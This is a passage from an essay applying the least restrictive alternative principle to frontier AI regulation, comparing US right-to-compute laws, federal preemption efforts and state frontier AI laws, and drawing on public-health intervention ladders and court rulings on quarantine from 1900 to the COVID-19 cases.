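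According to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*, Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that drafts conservative legislation for the states. Legislators in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota took up similar bills, while one in Idaho failed in committee. ALEC Action, the council's advocacy arm, argued in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that states had enacted more than 100 laws on AI and related technologies in 2025, and that many new laws would lead to micromanagement of developers and users. New Hampshire's bill did not become law. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* lists its status in June 2026 as interim study, meaning legislators set it aside for further examination.

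Ohio's bill is weaker than Montana's law. The version of the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* that came out of committee defines a compelling interest as one that the government cannot achieve "without burdening the lawful use of computational resources." Suppose Ohio could prevent a type of fraud either with a short reporting form or with an expensive license. Both burden lawful use, so the interest is compelling whichever one Ohio chooses. A court might still prefer the form, because the bill also requires restrictions to be narrowly tailored. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, urged the committee in testimony to bring the definition closer to Montana's.

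The Ohio bill also binds only state agencies and local governments. It exempts the General Assembly, which could still pass strict AI laws. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* dates the committee's amended version to June 10, 2026, and the full House had not passed it by August.

Gizmodo also reports critics' concern that these laws will mainly help large corporations by making it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects. The wording partly supports this concern, since it protects a student with a laptop and a company with a data center in the same terms. The effect would depend on how courts apply that wording. A rule that covered only the largest training runs would restrict a handful of companies and almost no one else, so it should be easier to defend than a general licensing requirement for AI. But neither Montana's law nor Ohio's bill requires a developer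 to show that it could not get the same benefits with less risk to the public.

### The "minimally burdensome" standard

The federal government has adopted similar language. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) that made it US policy to preserve and extend the country's global lead in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify onerous state laws and make the states that had passed them ineligible for some federal broadband money.

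A "minimally burdensome" rule is the least restrictive alternative only in relation to a goal it must achieve. The executive order's main goal is dominance in AI. It also says that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, and officials could look for the mildest rule that achieves each of those aims. But the order does not mention catastrophic risk, and without a safety target, the least burdensome policy on that risk is always to have no policy. Of the four options in the table, the least burdensome would be "no new rules" whether the risk was 10 percent or 50 percent.

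The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) repeated the phrase. It recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, bar states from regulating AI development at all, and create no new federal body to make rules for AI. States would keep their general laws against fraud and for the protection of children and consumers, along with control over zoning and their own use of AI.

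Necessity can support part of this plan. If fifty states set different safety rules, a developer has to comply with all of them, which is especially hard for a small company. A single, equally protective federal rule would be less restrictive. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from a think tank that favors limited government, supports a single national standard for economic and geopolitical reasons.

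But the argument works only if the federal rule exists. On frontier models, the White House asked that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what the models can do and that they consult developers in planning for possible dangers. It did not propose requiring developers to test their models or reduce the risk. Blocking the states' rules before Congress has passed an equally protective one would reduce the burden on developers partly by reducing safety, which the necessity condition does not support. A complete ban on state regulation of AI development would also block a state rule even if it were the least restrictive effective option.

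A proposal in the House of Representatives comes closer to a real comparison. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported in June that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had released a 269-page draft that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years and require audits of the most powerful frontier labs. Lawmakers could ask whether the audits would protect people as effectively as the state laws they replaced. Days earlier, according to ArcaMax, Trump had signed another executive order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A voluntary review restricts developers less than a compulsory audit, but it is an alternative only if the riskiest developers take part.

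Congress has been slow to legislate on AI. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted law, a 2025 act against publishing sexually exploitative images without the subject's consent. In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly.

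### Using both versions

The best argument for applying the test to regulation is that a government's rules also bind people who would never have caused harm. Mill worried about this when he considered a ban on poisons, which would have stopped honest buyers along with murderers. Officials also have an incentive to be too strict, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a new drug had arrived sooner. Requiring officials to look for a milder rule counteracts that incentive, and it protects millions of users as well as a few large companies.

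However, the test applied to regulation begins only when someone proposes a rule. Until then, no one has to justify choosing a dangerous project over a safer one. Under "no new rules," the government in the example infringes no developer's liberty, and the public faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. This is the best argument for applying the test to development as well. The developer decides how much risk to take and receives much of the profit, while the people exposed to the risk can't opt out.

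The two versions are compatible because they apply to different decisions. Legislators could require developers to show that no safer method would deliver the same benefits, while legislators themselves would have to show that no milder law would make the public equally safe. Requiring a license for only the largest training runs might satisfy both requirements. It is hard to rank real rules by how much they restrict, and to decide who should have to prove what. But the least infringement condition already covers both liberty and risk, so a government that considered only one would be applying it incompletely.

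If the government requires a risk of at most 5 percent and at least 80 percent of the benefits, it can reject both "no new rules" and the pause, which leaves testing and the capability limit. The limit is safer, while testing preserves more benefits and more liberty, so the choice between them is a matter of proportionality. None of the four policies meets the stricter targets of 1 percent and 90 percent, so under those targets the government has to give up some safety or some benefit. Better testing could meet both targets if it cut the risk to 1 percent without reducing the benefits, so developers who oppose a capability limit have a good reason to pay for testing research.

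## Ranking measures by how much they restrict

Anyone can give an imaginary law a restriction score from 0 to 10, but real measures don't come with scores. In public health, the best-known way to rank them is the intervention ladder, from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007). The Council, a British body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology, sorted policies into eight rungs. From the least intrusive to the most, they are:

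1. Do nothing, or simply monitor the situation.
2. Provide information, such as advice to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day.
3. Enable choice, for example by building cycle lanes or offering classes for people who want to stop smoking.
4. Change the default, so that a restaurant serves a healthy side dish unless the customer asks for chips.
5. Offer incentives, such as a tax break on bicycles for getting to work.
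6. Add disincentives, such as a tax on cigarettes.
7. Restrict choice, for example by removing unhealthy ingredients from food.
8. Eliminate choice, for example by isolating patients with an infectious disease whether or not they agree.

Officials need a stronger justification for measures on higher rungs. The Council meant the ladder as an aid to comparing policies, not as a formula for choosing one.

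Officials also need a reason to do nothing, which is the bottom rung of the ladder. The Council pointed out that people may die if a government sets no speed limit, or no limit on drinking before driving. In the 1930s, bovine tuberculosis killed about 2,000 people a year in Britain, and most of the infections came from raw milk. Parliament decided that the risk did not justify a law on pasteurization, which spared dairy farmers a restriction but left everyone who drank raw milk at risk. A pasteurization bill did not come before Parliament until 1949.

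### Disputes over the order of the rungs

Angus Dawson, one of Resnik's critics in the dispute over trans fats, thinks the rungs are in no clear order. In *Snakes and Ladders* (2016), he argues that monitoring differs from doing nothing because watching for outbreaks can take a lot of work. He sees no reason why a cycle lane should restrict anyone more than a leaflet does, or why taxing smokers should be worse than paying them to quit, when both policies push people in the same direction.

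A cycle lane arguably makes people freer, because it gives them an option they didn't have before. On the Nuffield ladder, however, every intervention counts as a loss of autonomy. Griffiths and West (2015) objected to this in *A balanced intervention ladder* and proposed a two-sided ladder, on which a measure can either increase autonomy or reduce it. They argued that some interventions belong on the positive side even if liberty means only freedom from interference, as it did for Mill.

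Dawson's larger complaint is that the ladder ranks measures by liberty alone, although the Council thought other values mattered. Suppose officials are worried about rising alcohol use. If they start at the bottom of the ladder, they will wait for each measure to fail before trying the next, even if they already have good evidence that information campaigns won't work. A tax that raises prices might work, but it could hit poor drinkers hardest. Shorter opening hours are higher on the ladder than a tax but might be more effective and fairer. According to Dawson, Britain's coalition government used the ladder to defend information campaigns and voluntary deals with industry, without looking at the evidence on what worked.

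One reply is that the ladder applies only when measures are equal in every other respect, a condition that Byskov (2019) discusses in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*. This limit would bring the ladder close to the necessity condition. Dawson expects measures to be otherwise equal only rarely, because changing how much liberty people have usually affects their health or equality too.

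Paetkau (2024) also argues in *Ladders and stairs* that the ladder puts too much emphasis on personal responsibility. Measures on the lower rungs tend to require more effort from the people they are meant to help. A blog post from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine gives the example of smoking. People have to read a health warning and act on it, while a ban on smoking in public places protects them without any effort. A warning on a chatbot would do even less about catastrophic risk, because most of the people at risk would be bystanders who never saw it. But rules for a whole industry can also be intrusive, as Tess Johnson argues in a reply to Paetkau, *Systemic intervention can be intrusive, too* (2024).

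### What makes a measure more restrictive

The simplest method is to count the options people lose. Suppose one rule bars a man with an infectious disease from going to work, and another bars him from work and his friends' homes. The first rule restricts him less because it leaves him more options. Byskov calls this the quantitative interpretation and thinks the Nuffield ladder is an example of it.

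He prefers to interpret restrictiveness qualitatively, by whether a measure takes away valuable freedoms. Caring for your children matters more than choosing between two equally good brands of washing liquid, so a rule that interfered with childcare could be worse than one that took a dozen brands off the shelves. The same rule can also burden one person more than another. Isolation is harder on a disabled woman who relies on her relatives for care than on someone who can look after herself.

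Byskov's method gives more sensible answers than counting, but it requires someone to decide which freedoms are valuable. He suggests a ban on sugary drinks in public institutions might be acceptable, assuming that buying them is not a valuable choice in itself. People who like sugary drinks may disagree, and a government could use the same reasoning to discount any freedom it found inconvenient.

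Neither interpretation settles how to compare a small burden on many people with a heavy burden on a few. Fumagalli (2024), in *Antimicrobial Resistance, One Health Interventions and the Least Restrictive Alternative Principle*, imagines two equally effective ways to slow an infectious disease. Officials could make everyone wear a mask on public transport or forcibly isolate a few infected people. If they add up everyone's burdens, the mask rule may well be more restrictive, because it affects so many people. If they look only at the person each policy affects most, isolation is more restrictive. Fumagalli thinks isolation is clearly more restrictive, so he rejects adding up burdens in favor of looking at the person most affected.

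His other example concerns drug residues in wastewater, which help bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Doctors could sharply reduce prescriptions for one group of patients, who might then stay ill longer and suffer more complications. Alternatively, water companies could upgrade their treatment plants while doctors cut prescriptions by less, and everyone would pay slightly more in water bills or taxes. The second plan affects far more people, but none of them loses as much as a patient who goes without a needed drug.

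Ranking measures only by how much the worst-affected person loses also leads to strange results. Isolating one person for 14 days would rank as more restrictive than isolating a million people for 13. Officials need to know how many people each measure affects as well.

People can also mean two different things when they call a law harsh. Giubilini and Savulescu (2019), in *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics*, separate coercion, which increases with the penalty for refusing, from demandingness, which is the burden of complying. A state could threaten heavy penalties to make people do something easy, such as taking fluoride pills, or gently nudge them toward something hard, such as going without antibiotics for a mild infection.

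Giubilini and Savulescu argue that coercion is easier to justify when it burdens people less, and that states should ideally force people to do only what they already have a moral duty to do. They think a state may penalize people who refuse vaccination, because getting vaccinated is a small burden and helps protect others. Quarantine is too great a burden to be a moral duty of this kind, so a state that imposes it should compensate the people it confines.

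### A ladder for AI

Legislators have produced many AI measures to rank. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US states in 2025 alone, almost 150 of which became law. These cover subjects as varied as deepfakes and biased decisions, but a few recent laws and proposals deal directly with frontier AI.

The mildest is monitoring, through the voluntary federal reviews that Trump set up in 2026.

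California and New York require more, under laws described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

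Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

The most restrictive measures come from one federal bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, which amounts to licensing. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence.

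| Measure | What a developer loses | What a user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review | Nothing, since it can refuse | Nothing |
| Published safety framework (California, New York) | Some secrecy | Nothing, and gains information |
| Annual independent audit (Illinois) | Some secrecy, time and money | Perhaps a little money, if prices rise |
| Federal license before deployment | The freedom to release a model without approval | Access to unapproved models |
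| Pause on advanced development | The freedom to build the most advanced models for now | Earlier access to better models |
| Ban on superintelligence | The freedom ever to build it | Any benefits it would have brought |

The Nuffield Council was mainly concerned with the choices of individuals. Even when a rule applied to manufacturers, as with unhealthy ingredients, the Council considered what options were left for the person buying the food. The AI measures on this ladder mostly bind a few large firms instead, so one law can be on two rungs at once. SB 53 gives the public information, which is near the bottom of the Nuffield ladder, but it also eliminates a developer's choice to keep its safety framework secret, which seems to belong at the top.

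The public's view seems the better guide. Byskov traces the least restrictive alternative to respect for people's ability to make their own choices about their lives. A corporation has no life of its own, so restricting its choices matters mainly because of how it affects employees, owners and customers.

Those effects can still be large. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers usually pass the costs of preventive rules on to consumers. They also warn that rules tend to be blunter when they apply early in the supply chain, such as to chipmakers, because most dangerous abilities also have beneficial uses. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. Enforcing restrictions on dangerous abilities may also require more centralized power, and small developers and ordinary users have reason to worry about who holds it.

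Doing nothing, or relying on a review that a developer can refuse, restricts no one, but it leaves the public exposed. The Nuffield Council noted that people accept more risk in a car than on a train, partly because passengers have no control over a train and a crash can kill many at once. The public also has no control over frontier AI, and a failure can kill many at once, so a government that stays on the bottom rung needs an especially good reason. Ranking the measures by the risk they leave the public to bear, instead of by the liberty they take from developers, would roughly reverse the order.

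### Where resilience belongs

Resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI, might rank low on both scales. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad portfolio of defenses against AI risks. They consider resilience the most neglected part of that portfolio and argue that it must become central.

Curl and Rozenshtein similarly recommend strengthening defenses, where possible, over restricting dangerous capabilities. Their examples include better ventilation and faster vaccine development to protect against engineered diseases, and AI tools that find and fix security flaws. These measures place almost no restrictions on developers. Some would count as increasing freedom on Griffiths and West's ladder, since people in a well-ventilated building can keep meeting during an outbreak.

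Resilience therefore belongs near the bottom of the ladder, beside monitoring, though it has a better chance of protecting people directly. Under the necessity condition, however, it is preferable to a license only if it would protect people equally well. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that there is no good defense against nuclear weapons, so governments have to limit the weapons themselves. An AI system able to disempower humanity might be similar. Governments can also combine resilience with licensing, as they combine medicine with quarantine in an epidemic.

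Defenses may also arrive too late. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing. Catching up might take more than voluntary spending. A rule that every hospital and power company must be able to operate without AI would be a resilience measure, but it would bind far more organizations than SB 53 does.

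Someone also has to pay for resilience. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, as Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. If taxpayers or hospitals pay instead, the people exposed to the risk pay for their own protection. The Nuffield Council discussed the opposite approach, making polluters pay for the damage they cause, as one reason to tax unhealthy behavior. A levy on frontier developers would apply that approach to AI, but it would also make resilience a more restrictive measure.

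### How the order changes

If officials count lost options, the ban on superintelligence may restrict less than the license, because the ban forbids one kind of system while the license applies to every advanced model that a company wants to deploy. But the count depends on how superintelligence is defined. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that someone could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models already on sale may fit that description, and if they do, the ban would remove far more options.

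The order also changes if we ask which valuable freedoms people lose. An agency that monitors a model in a laboratory hardly affects anyone's privacy, but one that reads users' conversations to monitor risk invades their privacy and may discourage them from speaking freely. That kind of monitoring could be more restrictive than a license, though the Nuffield ladder would put both kinds on its bottom rung.

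A pause can also be more serious than the number of delayed products suggests. Byskov lists access to healthcare among the basic freedoms that a public health measure should protect. Delaying a model that would have found a new treatment could deprive patients of something important, unlike delaying one that makes slightly better advertisements. But the catastrophe the pause is meant to prevent would also destroy those freedoms, which is a reason to accept some delay if the danger is real.

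Adding up everyone's burdens can make even a resilience program look restrictive. Suppose, with invented figures, that audits cost ten developers $20 million each, or $200 million in total, while a resilience program costs 150 million taxpayers $20 each, or $3 billion. The program is 15 times as burdensome as the audits on the additive measure, but the audits are much more burdensome on the individual measure, because each developer loses $20 million and each taxpayer only $20.

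But the individual measure was designed for people, not companies. If each developer has a million shareholders who share the cost equally, each shareholder loses $20, the same as a taxpayer. Counting the loss per shareholder removes most of the apparent difference, but it would not reduce the loss to an engineer who lost a job because of a pause, since that falls on one person.

Ranking measures by their penalties can also give a different order from ranking them by how much they make people sacrifice. The RAISE Act ranks low on both. It requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. The Sanders-Casar bill has severe penalties, with prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty", but its ban would require no sacrifice from a business that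 never intended to build superintelligence and a large one from a business founded to build it.

Conversely, a voluntary pause ranks at the bottom of the ladder by coercion, beside voluntary review, but near the top by demandingness. A developer would face no penalty for continuing, but it might lose its investors and its lead over competitors if it stopped.

Giubilini and Savulescu's argument about moral duty could justify harsh penalties in some cases. If a developer already has a duty not to expose the public to a serious risk of catastrophe, a ban only forces it to do what it should have done anyway. A developer who thinks the risk is tiny will deny having that duty, so the argument depends on evidence about the risk. The state would also have less reason to compensate the developer than to compensate a patient in quarantine, who usually did nothing wrong. But a general pause might also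 stop a careful laboratory whose work was safe. That laboratory would be in a position much closer to the patient's and would have a reasonable claim to compensation.

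## How courts have tested quarantine

A person in quarantine can ask a judge to end it. The judge has to decide how strong the officials' evidence must be, whether officials have to assess each person they confine, and whether they must try milder measures first or only consider them. Courts have given different answers since 1900, depending largely on whether officials were confining one person or restricting a whole population.

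### Plague in San Francisco

In March 1900, San Francisco health officials suspected plague in a Chinese laborer who had died in a Chinatown hotel. By May the city was barring Chinese and other Asian residents, and no one else, from leaving unless they accepted an injection of the Haffkine prophylactic, an early plague vaccine. Wong Wai sued on behalf of the city's 25,000 Chinese residents.

In *Wong Wai v. Williamson* (1900), Judge William Morrow of the federal circuit court ordered the city to stop. The officials had classified people by race without asking where they had lived or whether they had been exposed to plague. The officials' lawyer suggested that Chinese people were more likely to catch it, but offered no evidence.

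Morrow thought another fault was more serious. The vaccine was meant for people about to enter an infected place. The surgeon general had warned in his own instructions that it could kill someone already infected, and had recommended a different serum for people who might have been exposed. Injecting people as they left San Francisco therefore did nothing to protect the city's health. Morrow could find the measure ineffective without medical training, because it contradicted the government's own instructions.

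The board of health then put a cordon around 12 blocks of Chinatown, confining about 10,000 people. Jew Ho ran a grocery on Stockton Street, inside the cordon, and customers from outside could no longer reach it. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900), the board argued that the court had no authority to examine its decision. Morrow said the court would give officials "the widest discretion" in a great calamity, but that it had the authority to decide whether the quarantine was reasonable and necessary.

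Morrow found that the cordon would probably spread plague. Health officers normally isolated the infected house first, to confine the disease to as few people as possible. Here they had enclosed a whole district, including blocks with no reported cases, and let everyone inside shop and mix freely. Isolating the suspected houses would have restricted far fewer people and worked better, so he did not have to weigh liberty against safety.

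The cordon also ran behind certain buildings to leave out occupants who weren't Chinese. Officials explained that Chinese residents might pass the disease to one another. Morrow held that this didn't justify treating neighbors differently, and that the quarantine violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

Morrow was much more cautious about whether there was any plague at all. Several doctors testified that the dead had suffered from other illnesses, while the board's doctors insisted that it was plague. Morrow wrote that the evidence convinced him there was no plague, but he left the question to the board, which had a duty to act even on a suspicion. His injunction let the board keep isolating suspected houses. Plague had in fact reached the city, so it was fortunate that he did not act on his own view.

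### Jacobson v. Massachusetts

The U.S. Supreme Court gave officials more discretion five years later, in a case about vaccination. During a smallpox outbreak, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required adults to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, and a court fined him $5. He wanted to present evidence that vaccination was dangerous and did not work reliably, but the trial judge excluded it.

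In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a legislature could choose between competing medical theories. He said judges should step in only if a health law had no real or substantial relation to its purpose, or if it plainly invaded a constitutional right. He added that judges could also protect people if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety reasonably required.

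That last limit resembles a weak necessity condition. The Court did not require Massachusetts to show that isolating smallpox patients or offering the vaccine to volunteers would have failed. This standard was perhaps adequate for Jacobson, who faced a small fine rather than confinement. But other judges applied the ruling to much harsher measures. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court cited *Jacobson* when it allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman against her will.

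### Detaining tuberculosis patients

By 1980 American courts had strengthened protections for people facing confinement in mental hospitals, in cases such as Catherine Lake's. Judges began to extend those protections to tuberculosis patients.

William Greene was one of those patients. West Virginia officials asked a court to commit him to a hospital in October 1979, and a judge held a hearing a week later. No one had told Greene that he could have a lawyer. The judge appointed one after the hearing began, gave the two of them no time to talk in private, and committed Greene the same day.

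In *Greene v. Edwards* (1980), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia reasoned that a tuberculosis patient in a locked hospital loses as much liberty as a psychiatric patient does, and so needs the same safeguards. These included written notice of the grounds for commitment, a lawyer, and the right to cross-examine witnesses. The state also had to prove its case by "clear, cogent and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely true than not, but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

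Greene won, though the court delayed his release for 30 days so that the state could hold a proper hearing. The court ruled only on procedure and did not require the state to look for a less restrictive alternative, although the statute already required doctors to report a patient only when isolation at home or another local quarantine was unsuitable.

A New Jersey trial judge went further in *City of Newark v. J.S.* (1993). J.S. was a 40-year-old homeless man with active tuberculosis and HIV who had tried to leave the hospital against medical advice. Earlier that year, a hospital had discharged him in a taxi to a shelter and given him an appointment at a clinic a bus ride away. He had no money for the bus because his benefit check was going to a different hospital. When he missed the appointment, he was labeled "non-compliant." Free rides like those South Carolina gave its patients might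 have got him to the clinic.

New Jersey's law dated from 1912 and allowed a court to commit anyone with tuberculosis who was "an actual menace to the community." Judge Goldman interpreted it in light of modern due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Newark had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that J.S. himself posed a significant risk to others. Showing that people like him often did, or that his risk was "elevated," was not enough. The city also had to use the least restrictive means of protecting the public.

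Goldman assessed the risk with four questions from a Supreme Court case about a teacher with tuberculosis. He asked how the disease spreads, how long the patient will be infectious, how serious the harm could be, and how likely that harm is. Doctors could answer most of these questions. A test of J.S.'s sputum had shown active tuberculosis. The disease spreads through the air, usually after long contact, and most patients stop being contagious after two to four weeks of treatment.

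The least restrictive alternative depended on where J.S. could live. Goldman said that a patient with a private bedroom might be able to isolate at home. J.S. had only a shelter, where he could infect people with weak immune systems, so Goldman sent him to hospital as the least restrictive option "proposed to me." Goldman compared the options the parties had brought him, whereas the appeals court in Lake's case had told the government to search for alternatives. Nobody seems to have suggested that Newark rent J.S. a room and have a nurse visit him.

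Goldman kept the order narrow. J.S. could leave once three sputum tests were negative, and the court would review his detention in three weeks. Goldman also refused to let the city force him to give samples or take his medicine, because the drugs were toxic and taking a sample by force required a risky procedure under sedation.

The Louisiana State University law website that reproduces Goldman's opinion calls it an "aberrant decision" for comparing tuberculosis with mental illness. A sputum test is more objective than a psychiatrist's prediction that someone will become violent, so tuberculosis patients may need fewer safeguards. But the test can't show whether a patient would stay home if allowed to, and the prediction that J.S. wouldn't was part of the argument for confining him.

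### Trying milder measures or only considering them

Officials who skip milder options need to explain why, and Sweden lost a case in the European Court of Human Rights because it could not. Swedish authorities had kept an HIV-positive man, Enhorn, under a compulsory isolation order for almost seven years. He spent nearly a year and a half of that time in hospital against his will, according to the HHR Guide's *HIV, AIDS and the Right to Liberty and Security of the Person*.

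The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005) depended on whether confinement had been a last resort. Enhorn's isolation was legal under Swedish law, but as the HHR Guide's *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient* explains, the European Convention on Human Rights allows detention only when less severe measures "have been considered and found to be insufficient." According to Global Health Rights, a database of health cases, the government gave no example of a milder measure it had considered and rejected. The judges also thought Sweden had not struck a fair balance between Enhorn's liberty and the need to stop HIV from spreading.

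The court's wording is closer to Childress and colleagues than to Upshur, who wanted gentler methods to fail before officials used force. Sweden had to identify the alternatives and explain why they would not work, but it did not have to wait for Enhorn to infect someone. Some laws are stricter. Under New York City's health code, as Goldman described it, the city could threaten a patient with isolation only after the patient had disobeyed a less confining order.

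A requirement to consider alternatives is easy to satisfy if judges accept any explanation. An official could list milder measures, call each inadequate, and confine the patient anyway. How much the rule restrains officials therefore depends on the standard of proof, as a 2014 case in Maine showed.

New Jersey detained the nurse Kaci Hickox for several days when she landed after several weeks treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone, because her temperature was fluctuating. She then went home to Maine. *Mayhew V. Hickox*, in the Maine Law Review, recounts that she at first agreed to isolate herself there but later spoke out against the restrictions. Maine went to court. Its health official stated that a negative test did not prove Hickox was free of the disease. The official said "the surest way" to minimize the threat was to monitor her and restrict her movements for the full 21-day incubation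 period, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

Judge Charles LaVerdiere first signed a temporary order that barred Hickox from public places such as malls and required her to stay at least three feet from other people, Courthouse News reported. He lifted most of the restrictions after a hearing the next day. Hickox had no symptoms and was not infectious, and he ruled that the state had not proved by clear and convincing evidence that it needed to limit her movements. He required only that she accept direct monitoring until the incubation period ended on November 10.

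The state had argued for the surest protection, but the judge asked whether its restrictions were necessary. He could allow the milder measure because people with Ebola become infectious only once they have symptoms. If Hickox had developed a fever, the officials checking on her could have isolated her before she infected many people, if any. LaVerdiere also acknowledged the fear around her case and, in a passage reprinted by the Lincoln Daily News, wrote of "misconceptions, misinformation, bad science and bad information."

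### The COVID-19 rulings

COVID-19 was harder to contain in this way because people could spread it before they felt ill. Governments restricted whole populations without knowing who was infected, so judges could not ask for evidence about each person.

At first the U.S. Supreme Court mostly deferred to state officials. In May 2020 it voted five to four not to block California's limits on attendance at church services, and Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* in his explanation. By November, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and the Court blocked New York's limits on religious services in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. New York had capped attendance at 10 people in its worst-affected zones and 25 in the next tier, but had set no cap for shops it considered essential.

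The majority applied strict scrutiny because the rules treated houses of worship worse than secular businesses. It accepted that slowing the virus was a compelling goal, but thought New York could have used less restrictive rules, such as a limit based on the size of the building, since ten people in a thousand-seat church would be far apart. The majority also noted that no one had linked an outbreak to the churches and synagogues that sued.

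Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, rejected the comparison with shops because worshippers sit together indoors, talking and singing, often for more than an hour, while most shoppers soon leave. The justices disagreed about which activities were equally dangerous, which is partly a medical question. The majority's point about building size is more persuasive, because it suggests a milder rule and doesn't depend on a church service being as safe as a trip to a shop.

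Canada's Supreme Court was more deferential about travel restrictions. In April 2020, Newfoundland and Labrador barred non-residents from entering, with narrow exceptions. Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, wanted to enter the province to grieve with her family after her mother died. CFJC Today's *Newfoundland’s COVID-19 travel restriction a justifiable Charter infringement* reports that officials refused her entry on May 8 and changed their minds eight days later. She sued with the Canadian Civil Liberties Association.

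Under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a government that limits a right must show that the limit is reasonable, which includes showing that it impairs the right as little as reasonably possible. Taylor's side, challenging Newfoundland and Labrador's travel ban, proposed self-isolation on arrival, testing, contact tracing and a narrower ban on high-risk visitors. The trial judge found that no less infringing measure would be an effective substitute, as York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026) recounts.

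All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in February 2026 that the ban had infringed Taylor's rights but was justified. *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), a summary by the court's staff, gives the majority's reasons: cases and deaths were rising, scientists knew little about the virus, and the province had to act quickly. According to *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), by the Canadian law firm BLG, the majority repeatedly said that judges should not use hindsight, and warned that travel bans will generally not be justifiable outside a crisis.

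The ban covered every non-resident, whether infected or not, and made exceptions based on a person's reason for traveling. Such a ban would have failed the test in *Newark*. But Goldman knew that J.S. was contagious, while a province with little testing could not tell which travelers were contagious.

The Canadian legal scholar Érik Labelle Eastaugh, in *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights*, criticized the trial judge's reasoning before the Supreme Court ruled. The province had said it wanted to protect people from illness and death. Cutting the risk of infection by 20 percent or by 90 percent would serve that goal, but the two could require very different restrictions. The judge seems to have assumed that the province wanted to suppress the virus as completely as possible, which ruled out milder measures. As with the invented AI policies, the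 choice of target largely determined which measure was necessary.

The province had a reason for choosing a strict target. Its medical officer had some evidence that not all travelers would isolate properly. Few were likely to break the rules, but a handful of infected visitors could have ruined the province's realistic chance of almost eliminating the virus, at least for a time. Labelle Eastaugh accepts that the medical officer made a judgment of this kind, but objects that the trial judge presented it as obedience to a "precautionary principle" instead of examining it.

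The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The weakest says that a government may act against a serious threat despite scientific uncertainty. The strongest requires the government to prohibit an activity that might cause serious harm unless the person who wants to do it can show that the risk is negligible. The Supreme Court declined to adopt the principle as a separate rule because Canadian courts already defer to governments when evidence is inconclusive.

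### How far judges should defer

The best reason for courts to defer to health officials is that an infection can spread through a city and kill people while officials are still proving their case, whereas a quarantine that turns out to be an overreaction can be lifted. Judges are also poor at assessing epidemiological evidence; Morrow, for example, would have wrongly declared San Francisco free of plague.

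Lawyers can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure, especially in hindsight. If a city imposes a curfew at nine, someone will argue that ten would have been enough. Labelle Eastaugh notes that if courts strictly required the mildest possible rule, governments might be unable to justify any rule, which is why Canadian courts allow them some leeway.

One argument against deferring to health officials is that they have misused that deference. San Francisco's board of health was responding to a real disease, but its measures were useless or dangerous, and it imposed them on an unpopular minority. Goldman compared a claim of "disease" at home to a claim of "national security" in foreign policy. Other branches of government seldom question either claim, so officials can easily abuse both.

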